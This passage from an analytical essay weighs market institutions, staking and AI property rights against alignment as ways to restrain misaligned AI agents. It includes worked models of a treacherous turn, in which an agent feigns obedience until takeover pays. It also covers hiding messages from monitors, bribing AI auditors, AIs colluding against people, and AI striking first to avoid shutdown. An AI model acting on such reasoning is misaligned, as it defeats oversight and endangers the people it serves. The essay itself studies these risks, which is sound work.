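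Tomašev and colleagues worked out liability in more detail in the delegation paper. Suppose the buyer hires an agent to compare suppliers, and that agent hires a second to check the suppliers' accounts. If the check is wrong and the manufacturer loses money, its claim is against the first agent, which can then seek compensation from the second. Each agent signs a statement about the work it received, and whoever commissioned the whole job checks those statements. An agent therefore has a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully.

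Under the proposal, agents would also delegate only work whose result someone can verify. If a task is too vague to check, or checking it would take too many resources, the agent should keep dividing it until each piece can be checked. This makes bad work more likely to be detected when a job divides neatly, as with code that must pass a set of tests. It helps less with long-range research plans, which were also the hard case for Drexler's services.

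### How large a stake would have to be

Rearranging the compliance condition from the first section gives the size of the stake S that makes obeying pay, for a gain G and a chance of detection p:

S > (1 − p)G / p.

With a gain of 100, the stake must exceed the following amounts.

| Chance of detection p | If the agent loses its gain when caught | If it keeps its gain when caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
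| 0.1 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

At a detection rate of one in a hundred, an agent must stake about a hundred times what it could gain by cheating, which few small businesses could afford. Alternatively, the market could keep the stake the same and limit what the agent could gain. With a stake of 900 and the same detection rate, the market could trust the agent only with jobs on which it could gain about 9 by cheating. Tomašev and colleagues suggest something similar in the delegation paper, where agents with little reputation face caps on the value of their transactions.

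The formula also assumes that the enforcer never punishes an innocent agent. Suppose it wrongly takes the stake of an honest agent with probability q. Honesty then costs qS on average, and obeying pays better only if

(p − q)S > (1 − p)G.

If the enforcer catches one breach in a hundred and wrongly punishes honest agents on one job in two hundred, the stake must rise from 9,900 to 19,800. An honest agent would then lose 99 per job on average, almost as much as a successful cheat gains. It would have to charge customers for that loss or leave the market, so a very large stake is a poor substitute for an enforcer that can tell good work from bad.

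The dispute procedure also affects p. In the delegation paper, work counts as satisfactory unless the customer challenges it within a set period and posts a bond that matches the agent's stake. If an automatic check cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. The bond discourages frivolous complaints, but it can also discourage justified ones.

A customer might recover 100 by winning a challenge and lose a bond of 900 by losing it. If the agent's forfeited stake, also 900, goes to an insurance pool, the customer should challenge only when more than 90% sure of winning. If the customer receives the stake, a chance of about 47% is enough. When the stake goes to the pool, a larger stake could make cheating safer, because customers would have to post a larger bond and fewer would complain. The operators would do better to pay the stake to the injured party or to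 set the bond well below the stake.

### What simulations have found so far

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) tried several of these mechanisms in a simulated market. Most of their agents followed fixed scripts, some honest and others opportunistic, deceptive or hostile. The program estimated the probability that each interaction was harmful. Its measure of "toxicity" was the average of these probabilities for accepted interactions, and its measure of welfare was the agents' total earnings.

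In the main result, a market with strict rules had the same toxicity as one without them, 0.300, and 40% less welfare. But the strict market also had different payoffs and contained an additional opportunist and a hostile agent. The rules may have held toxicity down in a worse population, so the comparison doesn't show that they were useless.

Aiersilan and Savitt's runs that changed one rule at a time are more informative. Raising the share of audited interactions from none to half left toxicity almost unchanged, at 0.299 and 0.300. A 30% transaction tax nearly halved welfare and slightly increased toxicity. Making agents bear the full expected cost of the harm they caused reduced welfare from 262 to −68, while toxicity stayed at 0.315.

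A tax on harm can't deter an agent whose script has no way to respond to it, a limitation Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge. In a companion simulation, they combined the tax with an adaptive standard for accepting interactions. Toxicity fell by 34% and welfare recovered strongly. The main experiments are therefore better evidence of the losses the rules impose than of whether they deter harm. The program included staking, but Aiersilan and Savitt did not test it separately, so the stake calculation remains theoretical.

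The results on thresholds are relevant even though the agents were scripted. The circuit breaker froze agents whose recent toxicity passed a limit. Toxicity was lowest with a limit of 0.35 and higher with stricter or looser limits, and the strictest limit destroyed most of the market's value. In another scenario, some agents had scripts for staying just inside the limits. That market had a toxicity of 0.353 and failed the paper's safety criteria in every run. An operator who copied a limit from another market could easily choose badly, and agents might learn to work around even a well-chosen limit.

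### Governing interactions instead of a mind

The boldest argument in the DeepMind proposal is that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI or, in the proposal's more cautious wording, "may potentially prove to be a more governable substrate". The safety of a single system depends on aligning a thought process that nobody can fully inspect. In a market, the agents' dealings take place outside the agents themselves, so overseers can record contracts and payments, slow down a transaction, or cut one participant off from the rest.

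This argument has some merit because methods for reading a model's internal workings are still incomplete, as the proposal acknowledges, whereas anyone with access can read a payment record. A coordinator that must hire other agents to do dangerous work also leaves more evidence than a system that does everything internally.

However, overseers may see a message without understanding it. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which language models tried to hide messages in ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18%. If this ability continues to grow faster than the ability to detect it, the market's records will become less informative as its participants become more capable. The agents themselves are also opaque. A market gives overseers more outward behavior to observe, but it doesn't make any agent's internal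 workings easier to understand.

The DeepMind researchers concede several other weaknesses. They want people to approve consequential decisions, but they expect that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. If a thousand agents each ask for one approval an hour, they generate 24,000 requests a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request and works eight hours can handle 240, so even this fairly modest number of agents would require a hundred reviewers a day.

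They also expect advanced agents to operate just below any fixed threshold, as the buyer did when it kept each order under the amount that required a signature. They propose keeping the triggers secret and changing them, as auditors do. This makes evasion harder, but honest agents will also find it harder to know what will get them suspended, and their owners will find it harder to contest a suspension. Secret triggers work best for deciding whom to investigate, with punishment decided under published rules.

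Competition could undermine the arrangement. An agent that runs careful safety checks is slower and more expensive, and customers who cannot see the difference will choose a cheaper agent. The authors hope that safety certificates will command a higher price, but they call this a challenging problem because the risks of a complex task cannot always be estimated in advance. Requiring every agent to hold a certificate would avoid the price competition, provided that the market can keep uncertified agents out and customers do not move to a less demanding market.

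The layers together also provide much less protection if they tend to fail on the same cases. The central directory, judges and escrow accounts would be attractive targets for capture by powerful people or the agents themselves.

### An argument for both strategies

Some later work, including that of Pierucci and colleagues, has taken up mainly the institutional half of the proposal. Ruan (2026) goes further in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, arguing that the remedy for unreliable agents is institutional infrastructure rather than better alignment of individual models. He proposes separating the powers to set rules, carry out tasks and judge the results, so that no agent could approve its own work. His working paper has not been peer reviewed. It comes from a foundation that promotes a blockchain, and his scheme would use that blockchain's token for stakes and penalties.

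Ruan borrows from the DeepMind authors the idea of patchwork AGI and the worry that safe agents will lose business. They do not share his conclusion, since they also require each agent to be aligned. They do argue that more alignment research should concentrate on market design and interaction protocols, where they think researchers have done too little, but this is compatible with continuing to work on individual systems.

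In their later delegation paper, Tomašev and colleagues also rely on agents having good dispositions. They borrow from management theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain of agents, a harmful request can pass from one to the next because each finds it technically permissible. They want agents to notice when such a request is questionable, and then challenge it or ask a person. A contract can require this, but an agent will do it only if it recognises the problem and is willing to raise it.

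Under the 2025 proposal, the manufacturer's buyer would have to satisfy the alignment-first team before the institution-first team let it trade. It might well pass, since its orders are faultless on most days. If it did, the stake, the audits and the limits on its orders would have to contain a misaligned agent. They would have a fair chance of containing a buyer of modest ability whose owner can inspect the parts it orders. The proposal offers much less assurance about an agent that can mislead its judge, hide its messages and recognise when someone is testing it.

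## The case that self-interest would keep misaligned agents within the law

An agent that can mislead its judges might still obey the law if it gained more by obeying than by robbing people. Several writers think most misaligned agents would obey for this reason, provided that the law lets them earn and keep money. This is the boldest institution-first position, because it holds that agents would leave people's property alone even if they didn't care about people at all.

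In a 2009 essay favoring law over values, Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where they could make a living, buy what they like cheaply and not fear robbery. They would care much less about how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. Hanson thinks people should choose their future robots in the same way. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will be like retirees, with few skills to sell but savings to live on. They will mainly need the robots to respect property, and Hanson hopes the robots will keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves.

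The philosopher David Chalmers's ideal was for people to be able to prove that AI systems, and any systems those AIs built, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson responded that it would be far easier and safer for each generation to pay the next, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties.

### Giving agents something to lose

Matthew Barnett starts with misaligned agents that are too weak to take over the world. Their owners can modify them or shut them down at any time, so an agent with unwelcome goals has a strong reason to hide them. It might try to copy itself out of the data centre or ask for its freedom. Barnett would grant limited freedom, including the right to own property and make contracts. An agent with a lawful way to pursue its goals would have less reason to deceive its owners or revolt.

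Barnett's example is an agent of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Stealing them would risk deactivation, after which it could acquire no more, but it could take a job and buy paperclips with its wages. Owning property raises the penalty S in the compliance condition, because a court can confiscate it. The agent could also use that property to pay for computing power and accomplices. Barnett would keep some controls on agents alongside their rights.

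In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi claims that people would be safe even if they did no useful work and lived entirely on income from land and shares. This is a stronger claim than the one in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, where Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued for a similar set of rights but assumed that AIs would want to buy human labour.

Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he proposed that AIs be able to refuse work, demand wages, sign contracts and own anything a person can own. He would give these rights only to AIs whose goals stay fairly constant across situations, and he did not think the models available at the time met that condition.

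A company might see little point in building an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi answers that companies would have to train AIs that choose to hand over their wages, which would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan objected that a company able to do this could probably align its AIs in other ways, making property rights much less important. Assadi replied that the first AIs will probably be easy to align, but that values will drift over later generations and people will need secure property by then. He added that if alignment turns out to be hard, few companies will pay to build such AIs, and the policy will work as a pause. He would also accept a compromise in which the company receives part of the AI's income. The business case for building these AIs therefore depends partly on alignment, even though his safety argument does not.

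### Property as a focal point

The property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because a seizure would make all other owners worry that their property could be taken next, and so work and invest less.

He cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops. In the interview, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was in a civil war at the time, so confiscation cannot account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took crops from the people who grew them. Robbing owners who produce nothing would not reduce output as directly, so Assadi's argument has to rely on the fear it would cause among everyone else.

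He treats secure property as a focal point, a rule that each AI follows because the others do. Suppose each AI earns 100 a year under the rule "everyone's property is safe". If all the AIs switch to "only AIs' property is safe", each gains 30 by taking what people owned but loses an amount C every year, because AIs trust one another less and invest less. An AI that switches alone ends up with 20 after the others punish it, and one that keeps the old rule when the others switch ends up with 60.

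| One AI's choice | Others keep "everyone's property is safe" | Others move to "only AIs' property is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old rule | 100 | 60 |
| Moves to the new rule | 20 | 130 − C |

As long as C is below 70, an AI does best by following whichever rule the others follow, so either rule can persist. If C is 50, a joint move leaves each AI with 80, which is less than it gets under the old rule. If C is 10, a joint move leaves each with 120. Even when C is 10, an AI that is unsure of the others should move only if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that they will, because it would lose 80 by moving alone.

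The danger of moving alone can therefore protect people even when every AI would gain from a joint move. That danger disappears if the AIs can make agreements and trust one another to keep them, and then the result depends only on whether C exceeds 30. Assadi accepts that his argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they would gain by switching to another focal point.

The loss needed to deter AIs from robbing people depends on how much people own. If people hold a share h of all wealth and the upheaval destroys a share d, the AIs' holdings change from 1 − h to 1 − d, so they gain only if d is smaller than h. If people own 5% of all wealth, the AIs end up with less whenever the upheaval destroys more than 5%. This favours Assadi, who expects AIs to eventually own most of the world's property. But d could also shrink if the AIs came to believe that robbing people had no bearing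 on how they would treat one another.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, offers two reasons why a majority might stay loyal to the law without any kindness towards the minority. Anyone recruiting a majority for a robbery risks exposure with each new approach. And if the robbery succeeds, the robbers are left in a smaller group that has just shown how to rob a minority, so many of them could be the next victims. Both reasons weaken when an obvious line separates the robbers from the robbed. Everyone can then guess which side the others will join, and the robbery may look like a special case if no other line is equally clear. The essay recommends many different kinds of robots and human-machine combinations, all under one law, so that no such line stands out.

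### The rules that could replace it

Assadi considers three rival focal points: property rights for a single superintelligence, for those with superhuman ability to coordinate, or for AIs only.

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one superintelligence can do everything for itself, because it need not worry how others would react to a theft. Whether that happens depends largely on how fast AI improves itself. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there may have been an even chance that r was recently above 1. But developers could not add chips or outside data fast enough to keep up with a sudden acceleration, so he puts the chance of one at only 5–10%. He calls the underlying estimates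 extremely noisy. In the interview, he put the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

AIs that coordinate much better than people might band together against them, but Assadi expects limits to that coordination. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach an agreement if they cannot verify what the other side knows or bind their future selves. Sharing code would help less than people imagine, because nobody can easily read a neural network's intentions from its code. The parties could jointly build an AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

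Assadi adds that great differences in sophistication do not usually lead to robbery. Amazon can organise hundreds of thousands of people, yet it does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. But police and courts stronger than Amazon also protect the ice cream seller. People would need similar protection, which in Assadi's scheme would have to come mainly from other AIs.

A rule that protects only AIs would require AIs to unite as a group. Assadi expects coalitions that include both people and AIs, and he notes that most divisions between groups never lead to wars of extermination. He also thinks that denying AIs all rights would itself divide humans from AIs, as slavery divided people in Haiti before the 1804 massacre of the French.

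The historical evidence for Assadi's view is mixed. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, but British settlers destroyed Tasmanian society almost completely. Assadi attributes the difference partly to the enormous gap in technology and partly to the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The Cherokees fit his view less well. They had adopted American farming methods and signed treaties with the federal government, but Andrew Jackson's administration removed them from their land anyway. Assadi considers the removal irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises, which made later wars more costly. The case still shows that a stronger party may break a rule that serves its long-term interests, particularly when its government does not stop settlers from breaking the rule first.

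### Thompson's model of a predatory superintelligence

Assadi's argument requires many AIs that can hurt one another. By contrast, Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) how a superintelligence would behave if nobody could punish it. Thompson imagines one that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it.

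He begins with a superintelligence weak enough for people to punish. They will do so only if punishment costs them less than the theft. If a theft costs them 10 and punishing it costs 15, they won't punish it, and a superintelligence that knows this will steal. If punishment costs them little enough for the threat to be credible, and is harsh enough, the superintelligence will buy what it wants instead of stealing it.

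Thompson then removes punishment and considers competition. Several equally strong superintelligences rule neighbouring territories, and people can move their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The local ruler can take everything once, for a gain of R, after which people leave and it collects only L in each later period. Or it can skim, taking a smaller amount T each period and leaving enough to make people stay. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places now on one unit received next period. Skimming is at least as good as taking everything when

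T/(1 − δ) ≥ R + δL/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(R − L) ≥ R − T.

If R is 100, T is 60 and L is 20, the ruler skims when δ is at least 0.5. When δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 600 to the ruler and taking everything is worth 280.

The second restraint is that a ruler gains when the people it taxes produce more. Even if there were only one superintelligence and people could not leave, taking everything would reduce its later income, because people would have little reason to produce more. The same inequality applies, with taxation in place of skimming. Thompson expects a digital ruler to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But a system that expected its developers or a rival to replace it within a year would have much less reason to wait.

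In Thompson's last case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the superintelligence wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The superintelligence pays if the value of the trade, discounted for the wait until delivery, is at least what it could earn by ignoring people. If the trade is worth 80 and ignoring people is worth 60, it pays as long as a unit received later is worth at least 0.75 of a unit received now. Everyone has to hold back production, since anyone who built up a large stock would give the superintelligence something to steal.

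Thompson concludes that full predation, which in this model means the superintelligence takes everything, happens only if people can neither punish it nor leave, and it is too impatient to wait for future income. Patience matters most of the three because even when people can leave, an impatient superintelligence takes everything first, and they recover only part of their loss under its rival.

The ruler can do a good deal of harm without resorting to full predation. It may skim from people or tax them for ever and give nothing in return. It may also enslave them. Thompson expects a patient slave owner to provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raise lifetime output. By the same reasoning, the owner would have no reason to support people whose upkeep costs more than they produce. The model's optimistic result is therefore compatible with a future most people would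 consider a catastrophe.

### Agents that gain by breaking the rules

Assadi and Barnett both accept that property rights would not restrain an agent that wanted to hurt people for its own satisfaction. They expect such agents to be rare, because most goals are easier to achieve with money than with violence.

One of Barnett's critics replied that the problem extends to ordinary goals. The right to own property would let the paperclip maximiser get more paperclips, but breaking other laws might get it even more. Suppose people are managing their side of a contract badly, and an agent could double its wealth if they died in a pandemic. The agent can release the disease secretly, with a 40% chance of being caught.

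Suppose the agent owns 100, the crime would double that, and it has a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. It can expect to end up with 0.6 × 200 = 120, so a risk-neutral agent would commit the crime. Giving the agent more property would not help, because its possible gains and losses would grow together. The enforcer has to raise the chance of detection above one half. Barnett answers that in the near term people will still control much of the physical world and would retaliate, while later they will matter too little to be worth attacking. The first half of this answer relies on the enforcement that the critic doubted. The second half faces the objection that people harm wild animals that pose no threat to them, for example by clearing forests, because keeping the animals safe is costly. Barnett acknowledges this but thinks people's position will differ enough from that of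 wild animals that AIs are unlikely to treat people the same way.

A few lawbreakers could also weaken the focal point. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that the first seizure could make others more likely. If 200 AIs decide independently, the chance of at least one seizure is about 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that AIs would police one another to protect the system.

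### Owners with nothing left to sell

Thompson's rulers spare people because people produce something. If the superintelligence could instead take over the zinc mine and earn 70 a period by running it with its own machines, L would be 70. That is more than the 60 it could collect in tax, so no value of δ below 1 would satisfy the inequality. A patient superintelligence would have even more reason to take the mine, since it would enjoy the higher income for longer.

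Thompson expects people to remain useful through comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence could mine zinc better than people, it might do better to spend its attention on other problems. This is a reason to let people work, but it doesn't show that they would produce more than cheap machines could with the same land and energy. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes the point at which a replacement would use a person's resources so much better that stealing them would be worthwhile.

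Assadi's argument is meant to hold even if that point is correct. Filan asked him why AIs would not confiscate the property of everyone who contributed nothing and leave productive AIs alone. Assadi replied that AIs will become obsolete too. A model that is useful today may have to live on its savings once a better one appears, so it should fear any rule that allows confiscation from those who no longer contribute. Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might worry about how the others would react. If the strongest AIs did 60% of the work and weaker ones did the other 40%, the weaker ones might respond to a confiscation by striking or demanding higher wages.

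Filan answered that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and fill them with copies of themselves, an option that human conquerors never had. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, and that small models might remain the cheapest way to do repetitive work. Both men thought it unclear how easily AIs could protect their hardware. The argument also depends on AI progress continuing and on old models being hard to upgrade. Assadi suggested that if old models can always be upgraded, perhaps people can be too. Filan expected upgrading people to be much harder, because nobody designed brains to be upgraded.

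Human treatment of animals is a difficulty for this argument, because people kill pigs without worrying that future AIs might follow their example. Assadi replies that pigs never took part in a system of mutual restraint and that few people have thought about the precedent, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan observed that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians, though they have presumably thought about the precedent.

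### Taking property lawfully

AIs could also take human property legally if they first gained enough influence to change the law. Hanson raised a version of this problem in 2009, when he wrote that people in a democracy might fear that immigrants would vote to overturn the law under which they prospered. Assadi's list of rights does not include voting, but wealthy AIs could seek political influence in other ways.

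The focal-point argument offers some protection against sudden confiscation, even if a parliament approves it, because other owners would still have reason to be afraid. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* defines law by its purpose of stopping people from dominating one another, so a statute that permitted theft from a minority would itself count as breaking the law. But a slow change might not alarm anyone. For example, if property whose owner does no work were taxed at 3% a year, people who earned no return on their property would have about 22% of it left after fifty years. Working AIs would not pay the tax, and those that expected to retire could campaign for an exemption. Assadi expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions, but he distinguishes this from total expropriation.

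People could also change the law to confiscate the wealth that AIs had accumulated. This possibility comes up in a discussion of *Beyond Control*, an essay on the strategic case for AI rights, where one answer is that after enough rounds of trade, people would lose more in future gains than they could seize. But they might still do it in a panic or after an election, and an AI that expected them to would have less to lose by revolting first.

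## The case that capable misaligned agents would subvert any institution

An AI system that expects people to confiscate its wealth or switch it off has a reason to strike first, and people who expect that have a reason to switch it off sooner. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict would badly harm both. Salib and Goldstein think property and contract rights for AI systems could end the dilemma. Defenders of the alignment-first view reply that a legal right affects an agent's choices only while somebody can enforce the law against that agent.

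Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone. Parts of it go back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky and Soares returned to it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument assumes only that the agent wants something it could get more of with people's resources, or more safely without their interference; the agent doesn't have to hate people. The argument has five steps, and each changes p, S or G in the compliance condition.

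### 1. An institution is only as strong as its enforcer

The probability p that an agent is penalized for a breach is d × e, where d is the chance that the enforcer notices the breach and e is the chance that it can then impose the penalty. For example, police who know who committed a robbery still have to be able to arrest the robber.

p = d × e

Suppose monitors notice nine breaches in ten but can stop the agent in only one in twenty of those. Then p is 0.045, and the penalty must exceed about 21 times the gain. Perfect monitoring would only reduce that to 19 times. A stake in escrow helps because the agent has already handed it over, but an agent that no longer needs the market may not care about losing its stake.

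Yudkowsky expects both probabilities to fall sharply. He argues that reviewers cannot foresee what a plan will do if the AI system that wrote it understands the world much better than they do. They could check every consequence only if the system were weaker than they are in that field. For e, he imagines an AI system that pays an unwitting person to assemble part of a weapon, so that people lose before they know there is a conflict.

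Once p reaches zero, an agent will break a rule for any gain, however small. To illustrate this, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that wanted the Sun's energy wouldn't leave people their share just because it was small. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune was about $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

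A critic answered that workers regularly get more than $77 out of billionaires by working for them. Countries with almost no army also live beside much stronger ones, because war usually leaves the stronger country worse off than a bargain would. This is a good answer for agents of roughly human ability. It weakens as machines replace human labour and attacks require fewer resources, because people have less to offer and less power to inflict losses on an attacker.

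Human institutions restrain self-interested people. Most employees work for the pay, yet their company can still serve its customers. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* presents a similar hope for AI. According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), the book predicts that a variety of AI systems will reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution.

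The checks in human institutions work partly because each person is weak alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse or inform on him. An AI system that can copy itself and operate any number of robots would not have to recruit anyone. The comparison with AI agents therefore holds only while an agent depends on others for computing power, money and physical work.

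Even an agent that needed nobody might face rivals as capable as itself. One critic of Yudkowsky compared a rogue AI to a cat-food company that decides to conquer the world to make more cat food. Its competitors would keep improving their recipes and win its customers, while governments that specialise in preventing coups would defeat it. In a world of AI-run firms and AI-backed governments, enforcers would grow stronger along with the agents, and e need not fall. This reply can hold at any level of capability, but it depends on how far the strongest agent is ahead of the rest and on whether the enforcers' AI systems are willing to act.

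### Capital that can found a company

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distrusts comparisons with ordinary companies. In 2025 he argued that studying economics can make people worse at thinking about advanced AI, because the words "labour" and "capital" carry assumptions that such AI would break.

Byrnes imagines a combination of chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that could do whatever an ambitious adult can, including founding and running a company. It would have a worker's initiative and ability to plan and learn new trades. Unlike workers, it could also be mass-produced, as capital such as an injection-moulding machine can. People who think of it as capital, which does nothing until somebody uses it, will not ask what it wants or whether it might turn on its owner.

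In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes shows how this mixture brings two economic principles into conflict, though both have abundant historical support. The first is that labour keeps its value as a population grows, because people find new productive things to do. The second is that a product becomes cheaper as demand for it grows, because manufacturers expand and learn. The two principles give opposite predictions for the price of AGI. A high price makes manufacturers rush to build more, while a low price lets the AI systems find profitable new work, which raises demand. Supply and demand keep increasing each other without settling, and the economy grows explosively.

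Byrnes guesses that superhuman AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. At that price, a year of full-time work (about 2,000 hours) would cost less than $200.

Growth of this kind raises G faster than rule-makers are used to. When an auditor catches one breach in five, a bond of just over 4,000 deters an agent that could gain 1,000 by cheating. If the agent's business doubles every month, then after three months it could gain 8,000 by cheating, and the bond would have to exceed 32,000. An enforcer could tie the bond to the size of the business, but only if it could find all the agent's copies and subsidiaries.

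Byrnes's other complaint bears directly on the case for AI property rights. Introductory economics shows that trade leaves both sides better off than isolation, but it does not compare trade with killing the other side and taking their property, which is sometimes more profitable. Assadi, Barnett and Thompson make that comparison, so the complaint applies less to them than to economists who treat AI as another kind of machine.

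Some readers replied that economists understand their own terms but doubt that AI will acquire these abilities soon. Others expected shortages of chips and electricity to slow the growth. Byrnes answered that AI systems would redesign products around scarce parts and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. The shortages could still last for years and give enforcers time to adapt, but an agent with these abilities would remain unlike ordinary equipment such as an injection-moulding machine.

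### 2. A patient agent obeys until it can win

Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the point when an AI system stops cooperating because it has become strong enough to win. Until then, it behaves well to avoid suspicion, as a prisoner might before an escape.

Suppose an agent owns 100 and a successful takeover would bring it another 1,000. If it fails, it loses everything, so G is 1,000 and S is 100. An attempt this year would succeed one time in ten, so it would be worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 10 on average, slightly better than obeying. By next year, the agent's owner will have given it more computers and authority, and an attempt would succeed six times in ten. That attempt would be worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 100 = 560, or 504 today if the agent discounts the future by a tenth a year. The agent therefore obeys for another year, even though the compliance condition already fails.

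During that year, nobody can tell the agent from an aligned one by its conduct. A reputation system would give both larger jobs and looser limits, which raises G and may lower p. Patience made the superintelligence in Thompson's model gentler because it valued future income, but here patience leads the agent to build a spotless record that nobody can infer its goals from.

Institutions also tend to improve by learning from their failures. Legislators close a loophole after somebody uses it, and insurers estimate risks from past claims. Yudkowsky argues that this method would not work for an AI takeover, because the first failure may leave nobody to learn from it.

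Waiting is also risky for the agent, because developers regularly replace their models. An agent that expects to be replaced by next year has a poor chance of success now and none later. But with these numbers, it would attack this year only if it thought replacement was more than 98% likely. It might also accept replacement if its successor seemed likely to share its goals. Other misaligned agents will be less disciplined or will misjudge their chances, and their failed attempts will warn people. Such warnings are most likely while agents are still poor planners.

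Another reply is that an agent may not want to take over at all. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to question the common premise that AGI would use its power against people. Modest or cautious goals would make an attack less attractive. The following table shows how likely success must be for an attack to be worthwhile, for agents that own 100 and would have 1,100 if they won and nothing if they lost.

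| What the agent wants | Value it places on owning x | Attack pays if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, with no aversion to risk | x | 9% |
| More, but with a dislike of risk | √x | 30% |
| No more than 120 | x up to 120, then constant | 83% |

For the agent that has no use for more than 120, G is only 20. An enforcer that stops one attempt in five will deter it, but one that stops only one in ten will not. Modest goals and caution therefore raise the level of capability at which an agent rebels, but a capable enough agent will still rebel. An agent with modest goals may also want to disable anyone who could take away what it has. And developers would have to instil such goals and check that they had succeeded, which is itself alignment work, though perhaps easier than teaching an agent to want what people want.

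### 3. AI enforcers need enforcers too

If people cannot watch or stop capable agents, other AI systems will have to do it. *Resilience via fragmented power* compares this arrangement to a police force or an immune system. Its policing AI would let other AI systems exist but stop them from accumulating too much power. To do this reliably, the policing AI would have to be stronger than any system it might need to stop, and somebody would have to make sure it didn't seize power itself.

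Even an ordinary AI auditor raises the problem. Suppose a breach is worth 100 to an agent if the auditor says nothing, so the agent can offer up to 100 for its silence. The auditor earns 20 for reporting the breach. If it takes the bribe, a second auditor catches it with probability p₂, and it then loses the bribe and a stake of 200. It reports the breach only if

20 > (1 − p₂) × 100 − p₂ × 200,

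which requires p₂ to be above about 27%. The agent's p now depends on p₂, which in turn depends on whether anyone can bribe the second auditor. Adding a third auditor only moves the question along. The alignment-first view holds that the chain must end with an enforcer that would be honest without supervision.

Critics of this argument answer that the auditors could monitor one another. One suggested giving each person several AI guardians that all watch each other. If one guardian acted against its owner, those that reported it with proof would be rewarded, and those that provably kept quiet would be punished. If five guardians would each keep quiet half the time, independently, all five would do so only about 3% of the time. But guardians built from the same model may not be independent. For example, two copies of a system whose goal is to make paperclips have no reason to compete, because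 paperclips made by either copy serve that goal equally well.

Rewards for reporting also require someone to judge whether a report is true. In an online debate about this proposal, a sceptic imagined two AI advisers that agree about everything people could check within three months but disagree about what a policy will do in five years. Another participant suggested asking both advisers for predictions about intermediate dates to find their earliest disagreement, then testing it. A third expected advisers to build up track records, as human professionals do. Either method works if the disagreement appears before the damage is done, but not against a dishonest adviser that answers honestly about every early result and lies only about the last one.

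AI systems can police other AI systems well where people can verify the outcome. Once agents are capable enough to make plans that people cannot check until it is too late, people need some other reason to trust at least one of the AI systems doing the policing.

### 4. Agents that can trust one another can defect together

Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He expects them to cooperate with one another and leave people out, because people cannot verify the promises that the cooperation depends on. Bayesian Investor describes the same risk, that AI systems might maintain checks and balances among themselves and still act towards people like an unchecked government.

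*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways to establish such trust. AI systems might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly supervise the construction of a new AI. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, this new AI would pursue a weighted combination of its makers' goals, and they would hand over their resources to it. Twenty systems would otherwise have to establish trust in 190 pairs, but with a joint successor, each has to inspect only one system.

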